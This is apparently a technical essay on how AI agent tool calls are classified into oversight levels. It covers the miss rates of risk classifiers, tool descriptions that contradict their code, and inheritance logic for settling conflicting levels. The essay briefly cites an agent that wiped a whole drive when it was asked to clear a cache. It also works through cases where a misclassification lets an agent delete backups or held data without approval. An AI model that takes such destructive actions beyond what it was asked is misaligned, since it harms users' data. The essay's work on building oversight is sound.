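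Agreement doesn't show whether the model's errors make actions look safer or more dangerous than they are. Three other studies at least partly answer this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state just before it calls a tool, to predict whether the call's risk is low, medium or high. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had trained annotators label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, then had models predict the labels. Yao and colleagues had two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, judge the flagged tools from source code, with a third model settling disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of those tools and felt sure about 56.

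| Test | Riskier actions placed too low | Safer actions placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on GPT-OSS, 987 calls | 20 of 69 high-risk calls (29%) | 58 of 876 low-risk calls (7%) |
| Probe on Gemma, 1,004 calls | 28 of 89 high-risk calls (31%) | 63 of 870 low-risk calls (7%) |
| OpenAI's o3 on WebGuard | 49% to 74% of high-risk actions | Rate not given |
| Small model trained on WebGuard | 10% to 33% of high-risk actions | Rate not given |
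| Late-2026 models reading code | None found | 5 of at most 17 harmless tools |

The probes had overall accuracies of 90.3% and 88.5%. Most calls were low-risk, so a classifier that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% while missing every dangerous call. The probes labeled most of the high-risk calls they got wrong as "low". In the four-level scheme, that could mean running a call that should have waited for approval.

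The WebGuard ranges cover different groups of websites and, for o3, two ways of showing the model the page. The small trained model did worst on kinds of website that were missing from its training data, so other classifiers may also do worse when they meet new tools. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models probably miss fewer dangerous actions. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length raised its accuracy in most of the tests but usually lowered the share of high-risk actions it caught, a result that may depend less on when the models were released.

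The reassuring result in the last row is weak evidence about misses, because the models had labeled only 12 of the 60 tools harmless, which left few chances to find a dangerous one among them. The five errors were all false alarms like renaming a project, which the models labeled destructive and the people judged reversible or harmless. The rate of false alarms is probably lower on ordinary tools, since every tool in this check had already been flagged and even the harmless ones tended to look dangerous.

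The wording of a question can determine which kind of error a model makes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the descriptions of 400 tools with their code. People had found mismatches in 197 of the tools. When asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model missed 104 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it missed none but raised 53 false alarms. When the researchers asked both questions and had the model arbitrate between its own answers, it missed 5 mismatches and raised 8 false alarms.

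Something similar may well hold for placement, although this test was of descriptions, not risk. A model prompted with "Is this call safe?" could miss far more risks than one prompted with "How could this call do harm?", and a published accuracy figure for one wording may be a poor guide to accuracy with the other.

### Classification from described features

In the fourth method, a program chooses the class. Someone describes what the call does, and the program compares that description with the definition of each class. The definitions are usually written in a description logic, a formal language that lets software compute which classes are subclasses of others.

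Suppose the taxonomy defines DeleteData as "an action that removes stored data" and DeleteTemporaryFiles as "an action that removes stored data, all of which software can regenerate". According to its description, clear_build_cache removes the files in the build folder, and the compiler can regenerate every one of them. The first fact puts the call in DeleteData, and the two facts together put it in DeleteTemporaryFiles. Nobody has to choose the class, and anyone who disputes the result can see which fact or definition produced it.

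The typical error is a missing fact, which causes too much oversight if the missed subclass would have lowered the level and too little if it would have raised it. If the description of clear_build_cache omits that the files can be regenerated, the program stops at DeleteData and a person gets a needless prompt. If the description of a query tool omits that the records concern people, the program stops at ReadData and the call runs at level 0 when it should have waited. A description logic at least distinguishes "not known" from "false", so the program can report that the query tool's call belongs in ReadData and that nothing rules out ReadPersonalRecords.

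A simple version of this is already in commercial use. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, describes its method in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026). Each action has a field listing its effects, such as reading or writing, and StackOne derives the MCP annotations from that field. This should keep the annotations consistent with one another, but a wrong entry in the field still produces a wrong annotation.

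Wrong descriptions are common enough to matter. Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran their checker on 17,030 tools with descriptions, and it found mismatches with the code in 1,907 of them (11.2%). The real share is probably nearer 13%, since people found 5 mismatches among 200 tools that the checker had passed. But not every mismatch affects oversight. The most common kind, 35% of the total, was a description that promised more than the code delivers, which is more likely to put a tool in a class that is too strict than one that is too lax. Undeclared side effects, such as changing file permissions or sending the user's query to an outside server, are more worrying. They made up about a quarter of the mismatches, or nearly 3% of all the tools with descriptions.

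### Tools that can do almost anything

All four methods struggle to give a tool one permanent class when its calls belong to different classes. A shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent types, so its calls can fall in any class in the taxonomy. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools like this make up 14.3% of tools but 45.4% of downloads. They are also hard to identify. People matched the model's labels for generality only 72% of the time, and much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

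An author who labels a shell honestly has to label it destructive, and then even a harmless command needs approval. The alternative is to place each call by its arguments. For a shell command, this takes three steps:

1. Split the command into its separate operations. A single line can read one file and then delete a folder, and each part needs its own class.
2. Work out what each operation does with the options given. The Unix command "find" normally lists files, but with the option "-delete" it removes them.
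3. Work out what each operation acts on. Deleting the folder "build/cache" and deleting the root of a drive use the same command, and only the path differs.

An action's arguments aren't always enough to determine its class. A command that runs a script names a file, and the class depends on what that file contains when it runs. A browser tool may receive only the position of a click. The effect of the click depends on the page, so Zheng and colleagues gave their models a picture or an outline of the page along with the action. The models still tended to rate a click on "Checkout" as high-risk, although the button doesn't necessarily place an order. They made the same mistake with the intermediate pages of a passport application, where only the final "Submit" has legal consequences.

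Arguments can also mislead when their documentation is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 that gave a wrong meaning for a parameter. If a parameter called "path" is documented as a file to read, but the code overwrites that file, then even a careful reading of the arguments leads to the wrong class.

### No class, several classes, or a class only in name

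A call can be hard to place for three quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they need different remedies.

Starting a cloud server fits none of the five example classes, since it neither reads nor deletes data and isn't routine upkeep. It therefore has no level to inherit, and a separate rule has to set one until the taxonomy has a class for it. Some placement methods can hide this gap. A verb matcher returns nothing, which looks the same as "harmless", and a language model told to choose among the five classes will pick one unless the prompt allows "none of these". A program that works from definitions avoids both problems by reporting that no definition applies.

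The nightly job that purges old customer records belongs in both MaintenanceJob and DeleteData, so a method that returns both is correct. The inheritance rules then resolve the conflict between levels 0 and 2. Placement goes wrong only if the method returns a single best match, because that silently drops one of the two levels. A model that has to choose one class for a tool called nightly_maintenance may well choose the harmless one.

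The third case is a call whose name or description matches a class but whose behavior doesn't. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a real tool that was described as giving local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. That mismatch is harmless because both actions are reads. They also illustrate the category with a tool that is described as searching for a file but deletes it. Adding classes or improving the inheritance rules wouldn't help with such a tool, because the taxonomy already has the right class and the call is in the wrong one. Someone has to compare the name or description with what the code does, or watch what happens when it runs. A user's request needs the same check against what the command does. In the Antigravity case, a system that classified the command by the path it was about to delete, rather than by the request to clear a cache, would have had a chance to stop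 it.

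## When a subclass overrides its superclass

Once a call is in the right classes, a program still has to choose among the values the call inherits from them. The usual rule is that the more specific class wins, but systems built on this rule can give different answers for the same taxonomy. *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson, 1992) found the rule in every definition it compared, along with two other principles: a contradiction in one part of a taxonomy should not spread to the rest, and a conflict between equally specific classes should favour neither side. The paper adds that many different systems can satisfy these principles.

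### Paths and preemption

Logicians represent a taxonomy with exceptions as an inheritance network, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node is an individual, a class or a property. A positive link x → y means x's are normally y's, and a negative link x ↛ y means x's are normally not y's. The links must not form a loop, because if two classes were each a kind of the other, neither would be more specific.

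In this form, the example taxonomy needs only one property, NeedsApproval, because it uses only levels 0 and 2. Level 2 on DeleteData becomes the link DeleteData → NeedsApproval, and level 0 on DeleteTemporaryFiles becomes DeleteTemporaryFiles ↛ NeedsApproval.

A path is a chain of links that all point the same way. Only the last link may be negative, because knowing what something isn't tells you little about what else it is. If penguins don't fly and flying animals have light bones, nothing follows about penguins' bones. A path has the same polarity (positive or negative) as its last link. Two paths contradict each other if they have the same start and end nodes but opposite polarity.

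Preemption is the formal version of overriding. *A Parametric Definition for a Family of Inheritance Reasoners*, by Vogel and Popowich, gives a popular definition from Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. It applies to a path that runs from a call to a class *u* and then to a property. A class *p* preempts this path if *p* has a direct link of opposite polarity to the same property and an accepted path runs from the call through *p* to *u*. The accepted path makes *p* more specific than *u*.

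A program can then decide which paths to accept:

1. Accept every single link.
2. Reject a longer path unless everything before its last link is already accepted.
3. Reject it if a single link between the same two end points contradicts it.
4. Accept it if other classes preempt every path that contradicts it, leaving out contradicting paths that fail step 2. Otherwise reject it.

Because of step 3, a level that a reviewer sets on one particular call beats anything the call could inherit.

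### Redundant links and the shortest path

A standard example of a redundant link like the one on clear_build_cache involves Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are normally grey, but royal elephants, a subclass, normally aren't. Clyde is linked to RoyalElephant and also directly to Elephant. As with the cache, choosing the path with the fewest links can't settle whether Clyde is grey, because Clyde → Elephant → Grey and Clyde → RoyalElephant ↛ Grey have two links each.

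In an oversight taxonomy, the result can be worse than a tie. Suppose an agent calls export_patient_list, a tool that a hospital's engineers have placed in PatientExport, a subclass of ReadPersonalRecords. An import script has also tagged the tool as ReadData, because the tool's author marked it read-only. Three paths lead from the call to NeedsApproval.

| Path from export_patient_list | Links | Level |
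|---|---|---|
| → ReadData ↛ NeedsApproval | 2 | 0 |
| → PatientExport → ReadPersonalRecords → NeedsApproval | 3 | 2 |
| → PatientExport → ReadPersonalRecords → ReadData ↛ NeedsApproval | 4 | 0 |

The shortest path gives level 0, so the agent exports the patient list without approval. If someone removes the ReadData tag, the shortest remaining path gives level 2. The tag shouldn't affect the result, because it only records something the taxonomy already implies. Vogel and Popowich call a method stable if adding links for conclusions it already produces doesn't change its results. Counting links isn't stable, and it also penalises careful classification. The path to level 2 has three links only because somebody defined PatientExport, and each finer class inserted between the call and ReadPersonalRecords would make it longer.

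Touretzky replaced link counting with inferential distance, which compares the classes. Etherington gives a simplified version in *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*. Suppose something could inherit a property from one class and the opposite from another. If only one of the classes is a kind of the other, it inherits the subclass's value. Otherwise it inherits neither. ReadPersonalRecords is a kind of ReadData, but not the reverse, so the call for the patient list gets level 2 however many links lie in between.

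The same comparison works for exceptions to exceptions. In Etherington's example, molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods are molluscs that normally don't, and nautiluses are cephalopods that do. Fred the nautilus therefore has a shell. Likewise, an organisation could assign level 2 to deleting temporary files from a shared server, where other people's jobs may still be using them. That class is a subclass of DeleteTemporaryFiles, so its level 2 would override the parent's level 0.

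Some redundant links in a taxonomy are worth keeping because an exception can make them necessary. Suppose the class ClearCache has a link to DeleteTemporaryFiles, because clearing a cache normally removes only temporary files, and another to DeleteData, because it always removes something. The second link looks redundant because DeleteTemporaryFiles is itself a subclass of DeleteData. In the Antigravity case, the user asked the agent to clear a cache, and the agent's command affected a whole drive. If a checker had examined the target and recorded that this call was not in DeleteTemporaryFiles, the call could no longer have inherited from DeleteData through that class. The system could then have identified the call as a deletion that needed approval only through the direct link from ClearCache to DeleteData.

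Researchers have disagreed about networks like this one. According to Vogel and Popowich, the system by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky uses the direct link, which would give the call level 2. Boutilier's system treats the link as redundant and would reach no conclusion. Boutilier considers it ad hoc to use the link, but doing so suits oversight better, since a program should still treat a command as deleting data when it deletes more than expected.

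The result also depends on whether the program works down or up the taxonomy. If it computes a level for each class and copies it down, it stores level 0 on ClearCache, because DeleteTemporaryFiles overrides DeleteData there. The call inherits that 0 because ClearCache is its only parent. If the program instead builds paths upwards from the call, the call's own exception blocks the path into DeleteTemporaryFiles, so the override no longer applies and the call inherits level 2 from DeleteData. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (Gabbay and Schlechta, 2008) uses a network of this shape to argue for working upwards. An organisation that stores precomputed levels to save time should therefore recompute them for any call with an exception of its own.

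### On-path and off-path preemption

Now suppose Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant, and he has no direct link to Elephant. Both classes are subclasses of Elephant, and only RoyalElephant has a link of its own to Grey. Two paths contradict each other:

- Clyde → RoyalElephant ↛ Grey
- Clyde → AfricanElephant → Elephant → Grey

The definition of preemption given earlier is the off-path version, which requires only that some accepted path lead from Clyde through RoyalElephant to Elephant. Such a path exists, so RoyalElephant preempts the path through AfricanElephant, and Clyde isn't grey.

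On-path preemption, which Touretzky used first, is stricter. In Schlechta and Makinson's wording, every node between Clyde and Elephant on the losing path must also lie on the path through RoyalElephant. AfricanElephant doesn't, so neither path wins and Clyde's colour remains undecided. In the original Clyde network, the direct link from Clyde to Elephant has no nodes in between, so the condition holds trivially and the path through RoyalElephant still wins. Schlechta and Makinson warn that the term is a little misleading. A programmer who took it literally and checked only whether RoyalElephant lay on the losing path would fail to preempt the path that uses the redundant direct link.

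Sandewall (1986) argues for the off-path version in *Nonmonotonic inference rules for multiple inheritance with exceptions*. As Touretzky and colleagues report the argument, both routes to grey pass through Elephant, because African elephants only inherit the colour from elephants in general. RoyalElephant already overrides Elephant's colour. Routing the same general fact through AfricanElephant adds no new evidence, so it shouldn't count against the exception.

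Touretzky and colleagues replied with a network of the same shape. Marines and chaplains are typically men, and most men drink beer, but chaplains typically don't. George is a marine chaplain. Off-path preemption implies that George doesn't drink beer, and most readers will be less sure of that than of Clyde's colour. Marines and chaplains both differ much from the typical man, and the network doesn't record how many marines drink. If drinking is far more common among marines than abstaining is among chaplains, the better guess is that George drinks.

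Some invented numbers show how much depends on the missing fact. Suppose 70% of men and 40% of chaplains drink beer. Suppose also that being a marine and being a chaplain are independent, both among men who drink and among men who don't. Writing "odds" for the chance of drinking divided by the chance of not drinking, we get:

odds(marine chaplain) = odds(marine) × odds(chaplain) ÷ odds(man)

If 70% of marines drink, the same as men in general, the odds for marines and for men cancel, and George's chance of drinking is 40%, the same as any chaplain's. If 95% of marines drink, his odds are 19 × 0.67 ÷ 2.33, or about 5.4, which is a chance of 84%. Off-path preemption is therefore safe when the class with no value of its own is typical of its superclass. African elephants meet this condition for colour, but marines may not meet it for drinking.

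Al-Asady and Narayanan (1993) defended off-path preemption in *More Notes on "a Clash of Intuitions"*. As Vogel and Popowich summarise their argument, the rule that men drink beer is more general than the rule that chaplains don't, so doubting the conclusion about George means abandoning the principle of specificity. On this view, the network lacks a fact about marines, and the remedy is to add it. Touretzky and colleagues used off-path preemption in their later sceptical system, despite their own counterexample to it.

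It is logically fair to blame the network, but an oversight system still has to use the network it has. Suppose an agent proposes a call to clear the browser cache on an employee's laptop. The call belongs to DeleteTemporaryFiles, which has level 0. It also belongs to DeleteFromLaptop, another subclass of DeleteData, which has no level of its own and inherits 2. Deletions from laptops need approval only to the extent that deletions in general do, so DeleteFromLaptop has the same role as the African elephant. Level 0 is right because the browser can download the files again. Off-path preemption returns that level, while on-path preemption would leave the call undecided.

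Now suppose the laptop is under a legal hold, an order to preserve material that may matter in a lawsuit. The call's other class is now DeleteFromHeldDevice instead of DeleteFromLaptop. Its author wanted level 2 but didn't record it, because the class already inherited that level from DeleteData. The network has the same shape as before, so off-path preemption returns 0 again, and the agent deletes copies of pages that a court may want to see. No rule based only on the network's shape can give the right level for both laptops.

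Touretzky and colleagues suggest a repair in a footnote about the marines. If marines are unusually keen on beer, someone can add a direct link from Marine to DrinksBeer. Marines in general already inherit the property, so nothing changes for them, but the link counts as separate evidence about George. Similarly, whoever defines DeleteFromHeldDevice should record level 2 explicitly, even though the class would inherit it. DeleteTemporaryFiles can't preempt that link, because no path leads through it to DeleteFromHeldDevice. The result is a conflict between unrelated classes, which a program can at least detect, though specificity can't settle it.

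Another option is to make overrides weaker. In *Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization*, Sandewall (2010) returned to a similar elephant network with an exception that only withdraws the conclusion that royal elephants are grey, without asserting that they aren't. Clyde also belongs to a second class of elephants. If the two classes have nearly the same members, elephants in the second class aren't reliably grey either, and the network's builder should have recorded that too. If the classes are unrelated with respect to colour, Clyde should inherit grey through the second class. An override of this kind on DeleteTemporaryFiles would leave both the held laptop and the ordinary laptop at level 2, so the ordinary laptop would get a needless prompt.

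Off-path preemption is easier to defend when the override raises the level. Suppose an agent reads patient records from a test system. ReadPersonalRecords has level 2, while ReadFromTestSystem inherits level 0 from ReadData. Off-path preemption returns 2, so someone has to approve the read. The read is harmless if the patients are invented, but the approval is needed if a developer has copied real records into the test system.

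### The argument for letting the subclass win

Touretzky and colleagues justify specificity by observing that claims about subclasses can take account of exceptional cases. Gabbay and Schlechta put it in terms of sources: information from a more specific class is more reliable. When people write and maintain the taxonomy, the argument depends on three premises:

1. Whoever set the subclass's value knew what it would otherwise inherit.
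2. They meant to depart from that value.
3. They had better evidence about the subclass than whoever set the superclass's value.

If all three are true, following the superclass would discard a better-informed correction. They are easy to believe when one engineer writes DeleteData and DeleteTemporaryFiles on the same afternoon, but less so in a large company where a security team owns the top classes and product teams own the subclasses.

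The author of an override may not have known the value it now overrides, because the superclass's value may have changed since. Suppose a product team put level 0 on ReadSalesReports two years ago, when ReadData also had level 0. After a leak, the security team raises ReadData to level 1, so that someone reviews reads after they happen. The 0 on ReadSalesReports now looks like a deliberate exception, and it still applies because the more specific class takes precedence, although nobody decided to exempt sales reports from the new rule. A simple safeguard is to store the inherited value with each override when the override is written. If the inherited value later changes, the program can ask the subclass's owner to confirm the override.

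It is also hard to tell intent from a taxonomy, because a recorded value may not reflect a decision. The largest publisher in Trofimov and Novikov's census set its annotations from a template, but in a taxonomy built from them, each one would look like a considered judgement about that tool. An author can also have a firm view and record nothing, as happened with DeleteFromHeldDevice. Sandewall's general point applies to both cases. If a model leaves out important exceptions, no method of inference can make up for it, and the fix is to record them.

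The premise about better evidence is the most persuasive of the three, since the people who build a tool usually know best what it does. But they may know less about who else depends on the data. They also have reason to prefer low levels, because they put up with the prompts while others may bear the harm. When one of its two authors rechecked Waghmare and Sufi's registry, he or she changed far more ratings towards irreversible than away from it. This is some evidence, from one reviewer and one registry, that a first rating of a specific tool tends to be too lenient.

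Small classes also have short histories. Suppose 1% of all deletions are harmful, and a new subclass has had 40 runs without an incident. If the subclass were exactly as risky as deletions in general, the chance of 40 clean runs would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the subclass is safer. It would take about 300 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. An override deserves more trust when it rests on a mechanism that lowers the risk than when it rests only on a clean record. The override for DeleteTemporaryFiles rests on a mechanism, because software can make the files again.

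Even if all three premises hold, specificity may be the wrong thing to compare. Gabbay and Schlechta give the example of a dead bird, which doesn't fly because being dead overrules most of what is normal for birds, not because "dead" is a narrower class than "bird". Traditional networks can't represent the strength of a cause, so someone has to add a subclass for dead birds. A legal hold similarly overrules almost any reason for allowing a deletion. Adding a subclass for each combination soon becomes impractical, because 40 subclasses of DeleteData already make 780 pairs.

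The reason for an exception can matter as much as its value. *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, by Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, compares two exceptions to the rule that chickens don't fly. Wild chickens fly as other birds do, because their wings are stronger than those of domestic chickens. Chickens with jet packs also fly, but not because they are birds. The simple network is identical in both cases. The paper concludes that this network leaves out part of what we know, and for the wild chickens it adds nodes for strong and weak wings.

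An oversight taxonomy can do the same by overriding risk attributes instead of the oversight level. DeleteTemporaryFiles would then replace "not reversible" with "reversible", and DeleteFromHeldDevice would record a legal duty to preserve the data. These values don't conflict. If each attribute has its own threshold, the duty to preserve is enough to require approval, and the cache on the held laptop isn't deleted before a person has reviewed the request.

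## Conflicts between classes that specificity cannot settle

Overriding risk attributes instead of oversight levels removes some conflicts, but two classes can still disagree about the same attribute, or about the level itself. If neither class is a kind of the other, specificity doesn't help. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both:

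- Nixon → Quaker → Pacifist
- Nixon → Republican ↛ Pacifist

Neither path preempts the other, because preemption requires one class to lie below the other. In the example taxonomy, a nightly job called purge_old_backups, which deletes backups more than a year old, has the same problem:

- purge_old_backups → DeleteData → NeedsApproval
- purge_old_backups → MaintenanceJob ↛ NeedsApproval

### What different reasoners return

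| Reasoner | Answer for purge_old_backups |
|---|---|
| Credulous | Two separate readings, one with level 2 and one with level 0 |
| Sceptical | No conclusion |
| First-listed | The level of whichever class somebody entered first |
| Shortest-path | A tie, so an arbitrary choice or both levels at once |

Touretzky and colleagues hold that a reasoner must detect the ambiguity, but they accept that sound systems can differ in what they do next. A first-listed search never detects it, and a shortest-path reasoner can do so only when the two paths have the same number of links.

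A credulous reasoner draws as many conclusions as possible and keeps contradictory ones in separate extensions. An extension is a set of paths that respects specificity, contains no contradiction and can't be enlarged without creating one. The purge needs approval in one extension and not in the other. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion from a conflict it can't resolve.

An oversight system that has two extensions must still assign an action one level. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, considers three ways to get from several extensions to a conclusion. One is to pick an extension arbitrarily. People often do this with conflicting information, but two reasoners may pick differently, and so may the same reasoner on different days. Schlechta and Makinson point out that, if a system builds paths upwards from each individual, the usual definitions allow even a single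 extension to settle the same conflict in opposite ways for two members of the same class. Two purge jobs in exactly the same classes could then get different levels.

Another way is to accept whatever holds in at least one extension. The reasoner then accepts both that the purge needs approval and that it doesn't. A milder version concludes only that there is good reason to believe each. Horty objects that this avoids the question, since we wanted to know which to believe. The objection is fair, but the milder conclusion would still help a reviewer see what the disagreement is about.

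The last way is to accept only what holds in every extension, which is now the usual meaning of scepticism. It never produces a contradiction if the initial facts are consistent, but it assigns no level to the purge.

### When doubt about one attribute removes a restriction

Sceptical reasoners aren't always safe, because some turn a conflict about one attribute into a definite conclusion about another instead of withholding a conclusion. Touretzky and colleagues show this by adding two rules to the Nixon diamond: pacifists are typically anti-military, and football fans typically aren't. Nixon was also a football fan. Whether he was a pacifist is in doubt, so whether he was anti-military should be too, but a simple sceptical reasoner concludes that he wasn't.

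The same can happen to the purge if approval depends on irreversibility alone. Suppose the backups are on a versioned store, which keeps earlier versions of files so that someone can restore them. The taxonomy now contains these links:

- purge_old_backups → DeleteData → Irreversible
- purge_old_backups → VersionedStoreAction ↛ Irreversible
- Irreversible → NeedsApproval
- purge_old_backups → MaintenanceJob ↛ NeedsApproval

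DeleteData no longer has its own link to NeedsApproval. The sceptical system by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky reasons as follows, with "purge" short for purge_old_backups:

1. It accepts the links from purge to DeleteData, VersionedStoreAction and MaintenanceJob, because it accepts every single link.
2. It compares purge → DeleteData → Irreversible with purge → VersionedStoreAction ↛ Irreversible. They contradict each other, and neither class is a subclass of the other, so it rejects both paths.
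3. It considers purge → DeleteData → Irreversible → NeedsApproval. A longer path needs an accepted path up to its last link. The system rejected that path in line 2, so it rejects this one too.
4. It considers purge → MaintenanceJob ↛ NeedsApproval. Only the path from line 3 contradicts it, and a path with a rejected beginning doesn't count as opposition. The system therefore accepts it.
5. It concludes that the purge doesn't need approval, which means level 0.

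This approach is called ambiguity blocking, because a line of reasoning stops at the first ambiguity and has no further effect. The alternative is ambiguity propagation. A reasoner that propagates ambiguity reaches the same results in lines 1 and 2 but marks Irreversible as ambiguous for the purge. In line 3, the path through Irreversible can't support a conclusion, but it remains a possible counterargument. It therefore opposes the path through MaintenanceJob in line 4, and the reasoner does not draw the conclusion.

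Touretzky and colleagues argue for propagation based on what is conceivable. If we reserve judgement on whether the purge is irreversible, we admit that it could be. It could then need approval, so we should reserve judgement on that too. Makinson and Schlechta call the rejected path a zombie because it can still defeat other paths. Schlechta and Makinson later describe this as a third truth value, "invalid but still destructive", alongside valid and invalid.

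They also suggest checking a sceptical system against the extensions, and treating it as suspect if a reasonable extension supports the opposite of its conclusion. The purge has three extensions. In the first it is irreversible and needs approval, in the second it is irreversible but exempt from approval because it is maintenance, and in the third it is reversible and doesn't need approval. The first is reasonable, but ambiguity blocking rules it out without any evidence against it.

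The fault is easiest to see when the evidence about reversibility changes and everything else stays the same.

| Evidence about the purge | Ambiguity blocking | Ambiguity propagation |
|---|---|---|
| It is a deletion | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| It is a deletion, but on a versioned store | No approval needed | No conclusion |
| An engineer has confirmed that it is reversible | No approval needed | No approval needed |

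With ambiguity blocking, a disputed suggestion that the purge is reversible has the same effect as a confirmed one. If the store kept versions of documents but not of backup files, the tag VersionedStoreAction would still be true, and it would still let the agent delete the backups without asking.

The case for blocking is that one doubtful attribute shouldn't prevent a reasoner from reaching other conclusions. In a large taxonomy, propagation can spread a single doubt to everything that depends on it. If nobody is sure which stores keep versions, every maintenance job that deletes something from them ends in a conflict. *An Analysis of Defeasible Inheritance Systems* (Schlechta, 2007) treats the choice as part of the more general question of whether contradictory information is equivalent to no information. Blocking treats them as equivalent. This seems wrong for oversight, because the contradictory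 information about the purge includes a specific reason to think that it can't be undone. The extra conflicts from propagation take up reviewers' time, but acting on the conclusion from blocking could destroy the organisation's backups.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sceptical" means. Lynn Andrea Stein (1991), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance Hierarchies*, reports that Horty calls any approach sceptical if it gives one unambiguous set of conclusions. For Stein, a sceptic is unwilling to believe anything uncertain. Ambiguity blocking is sceptical only in Horty's sense, but an oversight system that runs actions based on its conclusions needs scepticism in Stein's sense.

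Stein also found that, under blocking, whether the reasoner reaches a conclusion can depend on whether a chain has an odd or even number of steps. This happens when each property in the chain counts against the next and each also has independent support. If the first property is ambiguous, blocking removes it, so the second has no opposition and the reasoner accepts it. The second then counts against the third, which becomes ambiguous and is removed, leaving the fourth without opposition, and so on. In an oversight taxonomy, adding one intermediate attribute to such a chain could turn a conflict into a clear answer, or the reverse, without any change in the risk.

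### Floating conclusions

Sceptical reasoners can also miss a conclusion on which every extension agrees. Suppose the company has promised customers that it will erase their old records. If the purge is irreversible, someone should approve it because a mistake would be permanent. If the versioned store keeps copies, someone should approve it because the purge won't erase what the company promised to erase. Leaving MaintenanceJob aside for the moment, there are two paths:

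- purge_old_backups → DeleteData → Irreversible → NeedsApproval
- purge_old_backups → VersionedStoreAction → LeavesCopies → NeedsApproval

Under a further strict statement, no purge both is irreversible and leaves copies. This produces two extensions. The purge needs approval in both, but the argument for approval in one conflicts with the argument in the other. Makinson and Schlechta call this a floating conclusion.

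A directly sceptical reasoner, which decides which paths to accept without building extensions, never reaches this conclusion. It rejects the paths to Irreversible and LeavesCopies because they conflict. Each path to NeedsApproval begins with one of these rejected paths, so it rejects those too. Propagating the ambiguity doesn't help, because a zombie path can block a conclusion but can't support one. If the link from MaintenanceJob is restored, a reasoner that blocks ambiguity not only misses the conclusion but returns level 0, because it finds no opposition to that link. It does so even though each reading of the evidence contains a reason for approval.

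Stein proved that no system based purely on paths can avoid the problem, because such a system accepts a conclusion only if it accepts a path that leads to it. Stein's counterexample is a taxonomy that leaves open whether a seedless grape vine is a fruit plant. If it isn't, it is an arbour plant, and both kinds are plants. The conclusion "plant" therefore holds in every extension, but only two paths lead to it, and neither is in every extension. A system must either accept one of these paths, and so rely on an argument that may be wrong, or reject both and miss a conclusion that holds either way. The proof doesn't depend on how the system defines specificity, so switching between on-path and off-path preemption can't fix the problem.

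Adding more truth values doesn't fix this either. Schlechta and Makinson report that a third value for zombies handles the cascade in the previous example but gives unintuitive answers in other networks. Schlechta showed that, under weak conditions, no directly sceptical definition with a fixed, finite number of truth values always gives the conclusions that all extensions share. This is because a conclusion may depend on how the reasoner settled a conflict much lower down, and a few labels aren't enough to record which choice led to which path.

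Stein's solution keeps track of the choices by giving each conclusion a logical formula that states when it holds. In one example, a platypus may or may not be a mammal, because it has fur but lays eggs. The formula for "produces milk" is then "if it is a mammal". If a conclusion's formula is true whatever choices are made, the conclusion holds in every extension, so the method finds floating conclusions. But Schlechta and Makinson describe a network in which Stein's approach reaches no conclusion, even though all extensions, on their definition, agree that something lacks a property. They attribute this to the way the approach decides which links are redundant. It counts a link as non-redundant if opposition is merely possible, and then fails to discard extensions that specificity should rule out.

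### Whether to accept a floating conclusion

Most researchers assumed that a sceptical reasoner should accept floating conclusions. In Horty's best-known counterexample, a man's parents are both about to die, each leaving half a million dollars. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht and will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least one of the two sums. His brother and sister, who are equally and extremely reliable, each write to him. The brother writes that he will get their father's money and the man will get their mother's. The sister writes that she will get their mother's money and the man will get their father's. The letters contradict each other, but each implies that the man will inherit half a million dollars. Horty thinks the man shouldn't rely on this, because if one sibling must be wrong, both might be. Perhaps the father's money goes to the brother and the mother's to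 the sister.

If "B or C" is true, and B and C each imply A, then A follows. Accepting a floating conclusion by the same reasoning requires the extra premise that at least one extension is correct. The network doesn't guarantee this, because a conflict may show only that the evidence is poor.

An oversight system could easily face the same situation. Suppose an agent wants to delete a local archive, and the rules allow this without approval if another copy exists. One monitoring program reports a copy in Frankfurt and none in Dublin, and a second reports the reverse. Both reports imply that another copy exists, so "no approval needed" is a floating conclusion.

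Whether the conflict should reduce our confidence depends on why monitors make mistakes. Suppose four situations are equally likely before any report: both cities have a copy, only Frankfurt does, only Dublin does, or neither does. Each monitor reports the true situation 99.9% of the time and otherwise reports one of the other three at random. The second row below adds a 1% chance that both monitors are reading a corrupted catalogue, in which case each reports one of the four situations at random.

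| Source of errors | Chance of no copy after one report | Chance of no copy after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.033% | 0.017% |
| Independent errors and a possible shared fault | 0.3% | 20% |

If errors are independent, the second report makes the floating conclusion slightly safer, contrary to Horty's intuition. If the reports could share a fault, their disagreement is strong evidence that the catalogue is corrupted, and the chance that the agent would delete the only copy rises to one in five. Horty's argument is therefore persuasive when the sources could have failed for the same reason, which is common when software shares a database or a network.

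In *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, Prakken (2002) argues that Horty's counterexamples don't show the inference to be invalid, because they rely on unstated assumptions. For example, if one witness says that Peter killed the victim with a knife and another says that he used a gun, we normally stop trusting both. Adding that rule to the network defeats both arguments, so "Peter is the killer" is no longer a floating conclusion. This keeps the logic simple, but whoever builds the taxonomy has to anticipate when sources discredit each other.

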